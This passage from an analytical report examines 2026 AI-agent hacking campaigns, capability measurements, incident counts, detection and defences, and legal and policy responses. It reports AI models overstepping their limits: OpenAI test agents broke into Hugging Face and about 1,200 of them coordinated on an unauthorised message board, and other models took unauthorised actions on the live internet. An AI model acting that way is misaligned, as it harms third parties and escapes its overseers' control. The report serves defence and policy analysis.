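|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

METR, a non-profit, tests AI models on more than hacking. The similar result therefore supports Ji's point that coding and hacking abilities improve together.

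These numbers are quite uncertain. Human experts attempted only a little over a third of AISI's tasks, and the completion times for the rest are estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in the spring, did so well that the test could barely measure their abilities. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, despite AISI's low limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

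AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole attack alone on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and a later version did so in six of ten attempts.

By December the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no route planted by its designers. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after this result.

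GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's hardest test, although in July it and a more capable prototype had broken into Hugging Face. The prototype may have done the hard parts, but a model probably doesn't need to pass that test to break into a real company.

### The models that attackers can get

AISI had switched off the safeguards of the models that solved Zero Energy, so an ordinary customer might not be able to get the same result from them. Most of the attackers in the table used cheaper, weaker models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

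If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy would appear in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps that closed models made from April onwards, so such a model could take longer to appear.

Price may matter more than the gap for attacks on weak targets. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and would cost an estimated $1.19 at the listed price of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far through The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. But at V4-Pro's price, the $4.17 that Snorre Fagerland estimated for each attempt in the 1,200-site campaign would buy about 350 million tokens, three and a half times AISI's limit for a whole simulated attack. The comparison is rough because the hacker used a different DeepSeek model. Still, the low price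 helps explain how a hacker with a modest model can get into so many shops, since the hacker can afford to keep trying.

AISI's ranges are also easier than a well-run network in some ways. The ranges it used in July started the model inside the network and had no human defenders to notice it and respond. Ji is right that models have improved in both of the ways she described, and this makes an increase in attacks likely. Measuring the size of the increase requires counting the attacks.

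### CrowdStrike's counts

The most quoted figures come from CrowdStrike. Adam Meyers said in September that the company had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in 30 days, more than in the whole year before (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*).

Meyers counted groups, so a group that tried an agent once counts as much as one that uses agents every day. CrowdStrike (2026) tracks more than 290 named adversaries. If all 26 groups were among them, about 9% of the adversaries it tracks had used agents that month.

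Comparing a month with a year is also difficult. Activity had multiplied by September if the earlier groups had each used an agent only once or twice, but had hardly changed if a couple of dozen groups had used agents all year. Meyers's figures fit both possibilities, though the first is more likely because ARTEX appeared only at the end of July.

He may also have used the word "agentic" loosely. CrowdStrike's October report covers only four groups, whose agents chose actions and ran commands between May and August, according to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026). Either CrowdStrike published only a small part of what it knew, or many of the 26 did not meet the stricter definition.

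George Kurtz gave a much larger figure on CNBC on 2 December. According to Thoelcke, he said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. AI-assisted attacks are a much wider class than agentic attacks, and the attacks CrowdStrike tracked are not a random sample of attacks worldwide.

Kurtz also said that 12,000 versions of ARTEX were in use, whereas ReversingLabs had sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified copies. He may have been counting every altered copy as a version. He said that discovered vulnerabilities had risen to 17,000 from 4,000 a year earlier, but defenders also use AI to look for flaws, so part of that increase may come from their work.

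An older figure shows how much the definition matters. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025. Suppose ten groups each carry out ten attacks a year. If three use AI in the first year and six in the second, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 30 to 60, while the total stays at 100. CrowdStrike may have allowed for this by following the same groups through both years, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether it did.

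Some of CrowdStrike's AI incidents are attacks on AI systems. Its threat-hunting report includes a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes to use computing that someone else had paid for. A campaign like this isn't evidence that agents are breaking into more companies.

CrowdStrike benefits from all of these numbers, which is a reason to want their definitions and totals before relying on them. Its quarterly revenue rose 28%, the yearly value of the subscriptions it added grew 58%, and its shares had more than doubled since January. Kurtz credited "tailwinds" for the results.

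### The 200 organisations in 14 countries

In November, EconoTimes reported complaints from overworked security firms alongside a figure of more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. That figure covers only the campaign that VAPOR PANDA began on 17 October, so it does not measure the general surge. Bot Mutiny reports that all the activity came from one ARTEX controller.

The 200 are also targets, and only nine had confirmed activity inside them. Counting all 200 as breaches could overstate the confirmed damage about 22-fold.

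The Swiss government's count from the same autumn is far smaller. It confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026). KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) points out that CrowdStrike's report on VAPOR PANDA doesn't mention Switzerland, so the five attacks probably belong to other campaigns.

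Four in five attacks in the Swiss count succeeded, almost ten times the success rate of the 1,200-site campaign. The most likely reason is that confirming an agent was responsible takes an investigation, and hardly anyone investigates a failed attack. If so, the Swiss count leaves out most attempts.

### What open servers and better searching do to the counts

For eight of the ten cases in the table, outsiders' information comes at least partly from files that the attacker, or the attacker's agent, left open to the internet. A list like this therefore mostly misses attackers who secure their servers.

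This bias makes the number of known cases too low. A different one affects the trend. If N agentic attacks take place in a month and researchers recognise a share d of them, the number of known cases is

K = d × N.

The number of known agent attacks can double because there were twice as many attacks, or because researchers became twice as good at recognising agents. Both probably happened in 2026. Fagerland looked for open Cairn panels only after Gambit had found Cairn on a hacker's server, and by November other researchers were counting ARTEX consoles in the same way. Popular harnesses also make agents easier to recognise, since each leaves similar traces wherever people use it. In 2025, an agent running on an attacker's private harness would have been much harder to recognise.

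Better searching is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though. ARTEX was not public before 26 July, so the attacks that used it are new, even if some of the attackers would otherwise have used other tools. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found agentic tools, including ARTEX and Cairn, in incidents that began in late August. They were already investigating the incidents and did not need an open server to find the tools.

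### Responders who turned victims away

Incident responders, the specialists companies call after a break-in, count cases whether or not they recognise the use of AI. On 9 November, NBC News reported that executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll said, without giving a number, that some organisations seeking emergency help had been turned away. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, said demand had accelerated in the previous two months.

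Reuters then surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies. Most reported large increases in October, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

| Company | What it counted | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for help from regular customers | Five times as many | Not stated |
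| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times as many | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double | Average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41%, severe cases level | October 2025 |
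| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat, but 23% more billable hours | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat | October 2025 |

Ten of these companies compared attacks or incidents with a similar earlier period, and the median change was a little over 60%. Kobie (2026) wrote in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that breaches had doubled, the top of the range Reuters gave.

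The highest figure in the table counts requests for help, which are the weakest measure of whether attacks are increasing. A company that hears about PHP2Shell may ask for help before it knows whether anyone has broken in. A victim may also call several firms before finding one that is available, so a shortage of responders can increase the number of requests even if attacks do not increase. Duplicate requests are less likely at GuidePoint, whose callers were existing customers. But the threefold increase that Wiz announced on 23 November was in requests to investigate suspected breaches.

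Stories about firms turning victims away exaggerate growth even more. If a firm gets D requests in a month and can take C, it turns away

T = D − C

whenever D is larger than C. With room for 100 cases and 101 requests, it turns away one victim. If requests rise by 60%, to about 162, it turns away 62. Segal said that Sygnia rejected as many victims on 29 October as from January to June, which sounds like an explosion but could follow from a moderate increase at a firm that was already nearly full.

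The shortage is still a problem for victims. Marsh, an insurance broker, warned that incidents were increasing faster than firms could hire and train responders. Clients who pay a retainer may get priority, so a company without one may have to wait. Firms on an insurer's list of approved responders aren't obliged to keep capacity free.

Most of the companies in the survey sell security services, so they gain from reports of a surge. Firms with dramatic numbers also have more reason to share them with a reporter. But Sophos and Huntress reported no increase, even though they would have gained from reporting one, which makes the survey more believable. Most responders were probably much busier in October than a year earlier.

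### Did AI cause the increase?

Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) attributed the responders' workload to AI in its title. Reuters also wrote that AI tools were behind the surge, citing experts who thought freely available agents had made hackers much more effective. EconoTimes replied that these accounts did not establish AI as the cause.

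Counts of incidents can't show how many attacks AI added, because they don't record what the hackers would have done without it. Suppose a hypothetical firm handled 100 incidents last October, 10 of them AI-assisted, and 160 this October, 77 of them (48%) AI-assisted. Incidents without AI fell from 90 to 83, so all of the growth was in AI-assisted ones. But some of the hackers behind those 77 might have attacked anyway with other tools. If all of them would have, AI added nothing to the total, and if none would have, it added more than the whole increase of 60.

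Other evidence makes it more likely that AI contributed. The acceleration that Carmakal described began in about September, soon after ARTEX came out and while Cairn users were breaking into shops. Several cases in the table also show that agents let one person attack hundreds of organisations in days, and it is hard to believe that all of those victims would have been broken into without them.

Critical flaws also created extra work in October, however. The title of Jones (2026), *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, gives them equal weight with agents. PHP2Shell alone led many website owners to look for intruders. AI had helped to find those flaws, but that is a different cause from agents carrying out attacks.

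Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, made the best sceptical case in the Reuters survey. He was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Rapid7's number of severe incidents had not risen, and he described the increase in less severe incidents as "a year-long climb", which fits a gradual change better than the sudden arrival of a new tool. If severe incidents made up a tenth of Rapid7's total last October, the increase in the others would have reduced that share to about 7% now.

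Beek's figures are consistent with agents playing a large role. Cheap agents that try every weak website would produce many shallow break-ins and few serious ones, much as in the 1,200-site and PaperCut campaigns. But his figures are evidence against the stronger claim that attackers are now getting into well-defended organisations more often. Sophos's figures make this less clear, because the same number of incidents took 23% more hours. Its cases may have become harder, or its clients may have asked for more work on each.

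Google's annual M-Trends report, which sceptics can also cite, found that human mistakes and weaknesses in organisations' systems were the root cause of most successful intrusions. The report draws on investigations from 2025, before most of the campaigns in the table. Its finding is also consistent with agents playing a role, because a weak password is the root cause of a break-in whether a person or an agent guesses it. Agents make such attempts more likely.

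Official statements about single attacks don't help much in judging whether such attacks are increasing. Kobie reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, and that the Canadian government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. In the largest theft of October, hackers took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on the 29th. The Reuters story mentions the theft among the events of "Black October" but doesn't describe anything that AI did.

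Ransom payments and insurance claims would be a better check than most of these numbers, because whoever pays has a reason to verify the loss. But these records are incomplete, because spies don't ask for ransoms, stolen cards often cost the bank more than the shop, and many small businesses have no cyber insurance. Claims can also take months to settle. If cheap agents are mainly producing shallow break-ins, the number of claims for the autumn of 2026 should rise while the average claim gets smaller. If the average also holds steady or rises, Beek's reassurance about severe incidents would no longer apply beyond Rapid7's own customers.

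## How defenders, AI companies and governments responded

### Recognising an agent at work

To respond well to an intrusion, defenders need to know whether the intruder is an agent. On 24 November 2026, Dekel and Fakterman of Unit 42 described more than ten campaigns from July to September, against targets from government offices to hotels and farms. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, summarises how they worked. The attacker got into a server through a flaw in a web application, planted a web shell and then used an agent to explore the network, collect passwords and move to other machines. A person still made the larger decisions, such as attacking the payment system.

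Speed was the first sign of an agent. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once the agent took over. Averages over a whole attack look less unusual. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or one every 10.5 seconds, and a 12-day campaign had more than 8,000, or roughly one every two minutes. The agents probably worked in bursts with long pauses between them, so defenders should measure the gaps within a burst, because a daily total could look like an ordinary administrator's. Maintenance scripts are fast too, but they tend to run the same commands every time, while an agent chooses each command based on the last result.

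In every campaign, the agents also put headings in their commands and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half, the scripts contained notes on what the agent was doing and why. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) describes the same pattern in JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig documented in mid-2026. The agent in that operation recorded why it prioritized certain databases, which human malware writers rarely do.

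Comments alone are weak evidence, since many honest programmers now use AI to write their scripts. If Unit 42 recognised agents partly by these traces, its sample would leave out any agents that don't produce them. Attackers can also read the study and may start removing the traces. Speed may be a more lasting sign, because an attacker who slows an agent down loses much of the benefit of using one.

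In one campaign described in the study, an agent used stolen login details to reach a second server and spent 26 minutes placing web shells in more than 40 locations. A victim who deleted only one web shell during cleanup would probably still have an intruder. Agents also write new code for each target, so checking for known malicious files catches less than it used to, and investigators find it harder to link an attack to a particular group.

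### Ordinary defences

The agents in Unit 42's study were fast, and one tried five techniques in turn to gain higher privileges. But they mostly used familiar open-source tools, so well-known protections would have stopped or limited many of the known attacks.

| Measure | Where it would probably have helped | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Installing patches within days | PaperCut, whose developer issued patches four days before the attacker began work | Attacks that took place before the patches |
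| Strong passwords and a second login step | The 600 firewalls in Amazon's report; Aur0ra's stolen logins | Connections that an intruder already controls |
| Replacing old keys | VAPOR PANDA's use of keys from 2022 | Keys stolen last week |
| Taking unneeded systems off the internet | The forgotten control panel that Cairn's agents found | Shops and other sites that have to be public |
| Keeping backups out of an intruder's reach | The September break-in where an agent destroyed the victim's data | Theft of the same data |

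Some of the attacks also provide direct evidence that such measures work against agents. For example, login requirements stopped knaithe's agent on all three vulnerable servers it found. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, the hacker tried more than 460 targets by hand and by agent, and Unit 42 confirmed only three successful attacks. That figure apparently leaves out 11 servers on which the hacker ran commands, but even counting those, only about 3% of the attempts succeeded.

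Agents do make one old piece of advice more urgent. Suppose a company has n systems that anyone can reach from the internet, and each has a probability q of containing a weakness that an agent could use. If the weaknesses are independent, the probability of at least one way in is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 1%, P is 63% with 100 systems and 18% with 20. To reduce P to 18% while keeping all 100 systems online, the company would have to reduce q to 0.2%, which means maintaining every system about five times as well. An agent that costs a few dollars can try all 100 systems, while a human intruder might never have got round to them all.

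### Defensive agents

In August, Unit 42 warned that organisations were unprepared for the next wave of agentic attacks (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power from defenders to attackers*). Security companies now offer agents and models to help them prepare. *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity* (Veiga, 2026) describes CrowdStrike's SafeMind as a family of models, including an offensive one, built with the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced more than 35 partner products and services that use its cyber models. Google Cloud's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) provides free guidance from Google's threat analysts and Mandiant on dealing with ARTEX and similar tools.

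The main argument for automation is that people can't react quickly enough. In the PaperCut campaign, an American high school lost control of its network in seven minutes, and few schools have someone watching for alarms around the clock. But sellers can exaggerate the point. Dave Vellante, an analyst at CrowdStrike's September conference, summed up George Kurtz's message as "There is no breakout time." CrowdStrike's own average breakout time for 2025 was 29 minutes. The two attacks that Unit 42 timed lasted two days and 12 days, so someone who received a clear alarm early in either would have had time to respond.

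Most of the evidence that defensive agents work comes from companies that sell them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives a typical example in *The Defender's Window*. He asked one of the company's models to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. He thought many of them probably weren't exploitable on their own. A simple personal site is also much easier to repair than a hospital's network.

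Hugging Face's experience is better evidence, because the company was a real victim and its agents reconstructed the intrusion in hours. But it is still one company's account, and that company has unusual expertise in AI. OpenAI's experience is less encouraging. Brockman wrote in August that AI sorts almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them, yet the company had missed warning signs during the Hugging Face incident in July. He didn't say whether AI was already sorting the alerts then.

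Brockman also suggests an inexpensive way for buyers to collect their own evidence: give an agent read-only access to alerts that their staff have already resolved, then compare its conclusions with the staff's. This test won't show how the agent handles an attack that nobody noticed, but it would expose a poor product before the agent had permission to change anything.

### The open letter of August 2026

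On 27 August, OpenAI published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. According to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), more than 100 organisations supported it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard. The number later passed 150. The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. The increase that incident responders reported in October is consistent with at least the prediction that attacks would become more widespread.

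The letter has a list of requests for each of four groups:

- Every organisation should treat cyber defence like an emergency that only critical business operations can outrank. It should repair the most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the repairs work. To save money, it can use cheaper models for broad checks and the strongest ones for the hardest problems.
- Security companies should make AI tools affordable and usable for operators of essential services, and help them in person.
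- Governments should pay for defence where essential services can't, speed up trusted-access schemes and "impose costs on attackers".
- AI companies should provide access, money and training, and make sure that agents' identities are traceable.

The signatories promised much less than they asked for. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that the letter has no deadlines, binding requirements or amounts of money. Some signatories used the occasion to mention products they already sold. OpenAI also sells the kind of model it wants defenders to use, and the year's best-known example of the danger had just come from its own models. None of this makes the advice wrong, and much of it, such as limiting permissions and installing patches, doesn't require buying anything from OpenAI.

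SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI made three specific commitments with the letter, including subsidised access to its cyber models. A week later, OpenAI valued its support at $1 billion, to be used over about six months. The support goes first to water systems, electricity grids, local governments and small banks in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) explains that such organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their security.

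Much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products rather than cash, and that access probably cost the company less to provide than its listed price. A small water company also needs somebody who can judge a proposed fix and install it while keeping the water running. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC, an American centre that shares threat information among public bodies, therefore combines access with training and direct help. After earlier attacks on water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use and support. OpenAI says their teams fixed flaws without interrupting the water supply.

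Governments are using the models too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. That is more than 200 times what the agents in one ARTEX intrusion used for planning, so this is more than a small trial. But dollars and tokens don't measure how many organisations are protected, how quickly attacks are contained or whether fixes work, which are the measures of progress the letter had suggested for security companies.

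### What AI companies did about misuse

AI companies have several ways to stop criminals from using their models. The oldest is to ban accounts, as Anthropic did after the espionage case of 2025 and OpenAI did with an account it linked to knaithe. But companies ban an account only after somebody has noticed the misuse, and the attacker can open or steal another.

Misuse filters can act sooner because they check requests as they arrive, but attackers and defenders ask for similar things. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 10,000 requests about hacking, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 95 harmful requests and 198 legitimate ones. About two in three blocked requests would come from people like Hugging Face's investigators. Any provider with far more honest customers than criminals has this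 problem, and making the filter stricter usually makes it worse.

Anthropic has concluded that its filters aren't good enough for its next models. In an essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its researchers have six weeks to develop new protections before training of the next model begins, and Amodei said the company could extend this delay if he wasn't satisfied with their progress by January. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and gave outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

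The pause costs Anthropic sales, so it is more convincing than a promise. But the pause doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, such as the older one the September card thief used. Against attackers like this, better filters on old models would do more than a delay to new ones.

OpenAI restricts who can use its strongest cyber models. Its Daybreak programme has a Blue tier, which gives verified defenders its mainline models for common security work, and a Red tier, which gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. By early September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval. Brockman acknowledged that since OpenAI began restricting these abilities, other companies had released open-weight models only a few months behind. The restriction therefore gives defenders a few months' head start, which helps only if they fix their systems in that time.

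None of these measures stops an attacker who uses another company's model, as many of the known attackers did with DeepSeek's, or who runs a downloaded copy. American companies can make their own models harder to misuse, which probably stops some careless or inexperienced criminals, but an attacker willing to use a model a few months behind the best can get one elsewhere.

### Who is responsible when an agent hacks

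Joseph Steinberg told Lake that if an AI hacks, "the parties that own it should be held responsible criminally". He considered it insane to call the AI an autonomous being, because its owners receive the profits.

Existing law already covers attacks in which a criminal directs the agent. Someone who sends Cairn to break into a shop is responsible in much the same way as someone who uses any other hacking tool. The problem is finding and arresting that person, as South Korea's police have discovered. Steinberg's rule would add little here, and it isn't clear whom it would cover, because the owner could be the hacker who runs a downloaded model, the company that trained it or the programmer who wrote the harness.

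His argument matters more for agents that stray from a test. Such incidents were common in the summer of 2026. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, reports in its *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* that a Meta model compromised another organisation's systems, and that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 19 instances. It lists these incidents as AI activity and knaithe's DeepSeek campaign as espionage, a useful distinction that many press accounts did not make.

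The main legal reply to Steinberg concerns intent. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and the basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's researchers meant to test their models but did not, as far as anyone knows, mean to break into Hugging Face. Steinberg is right that an AI model can't take the blame for them, but that doesn't show that they had the state of mind these crimes require.

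A civil claim would be easier, because a victim can generally sue for negligence without proving intent. The facts of the July case might support one. TechInformed cites an independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The actions that Hugging Face recovered span five days, so a court could reasonably ask why nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents sooner.

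Legislators could also create an offence of recklessly letting an AI system attack others. This would come close to what Steinberg wants without making every accident a crime. A company that ran hacking tests on connected machines after the summer of 2026 could hardly argue that the risk was unknown. But companies afraid of prosecution might hide incidents, and many past incidents became public only because a developer reported them. The law could discourage this by being more lenient with companies that report incidents promptly.

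Steinberg's other demand, testing only on machines with no internet connection, is easier to meet. Lake reports that the UK AI Security Institute is running such tests offline until it has stronger controls. The separation has to be complete, because OpenAI's models got online in July without a direct connection. An offline test can't fully reproduce the internet that an agent will later use, but developers can imitate much of it, and it seems reasonable to expect them to do so when they have deliberately weakened a model's refusals.

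### What governments did

The American government has been asking more of AI companies while weakening its own cyber agency, CISA. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the Trump administration cut CISA's staff by around a third in 2025. The agency could still order federal civilian agencies to patch PHP2Shell within days, but that order didn't apply to water companies, schools or shops. These organisations most need outside help, and OpenAI's subsidies now cover some of what the letter's signatories asked governments to pay for.

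The US government has also taken steps on the most capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended that AI companies bring in outside evaluators, and that the government has arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Evaluators might notice an agent that strays, and a hotline might prevent a misunderstanding about such an agent. Neither measure would do much against a criminal with ARTEX, and China is unlikely to report its own espionage through the hotline.

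Amodei wants Congress to go further, with legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI systems can speed up their own development, and control the overall pace of frontier AI. He wrote that the risk of a cyberattack depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, which is true of models that developers can still control. Johnson notes that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. Democrats won that majority in November but don't take control until January.

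Governments can also target attackers' infrastructure. CERT-EU reports that on 26 August American authorities seized internet domains used by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which disabled two of its hacking platforms. CERT-EU does not link those platforms to AI agents, but the same method could work against rented servers that run Cairn or ARTEX. The effect of a seizure may be brief, since attackers can set up new servers, as the September card thief did.

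Britain has concentrated on measurement and advice. The AI Security Institute tests what models can do, and the National Cyber Security Centre used the institute's latest results to urge organisations to reconsider their risks. This gives defenders early warning, but they have to pay for the response themselves.

The most relevant law is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, including Chinese ones, so in principle they apply more widely than any American company's filters. But they don't bind a criminal who has a copy of a model. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear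 whether this exemption covers a model that escapes from a closed test onto the live internet.
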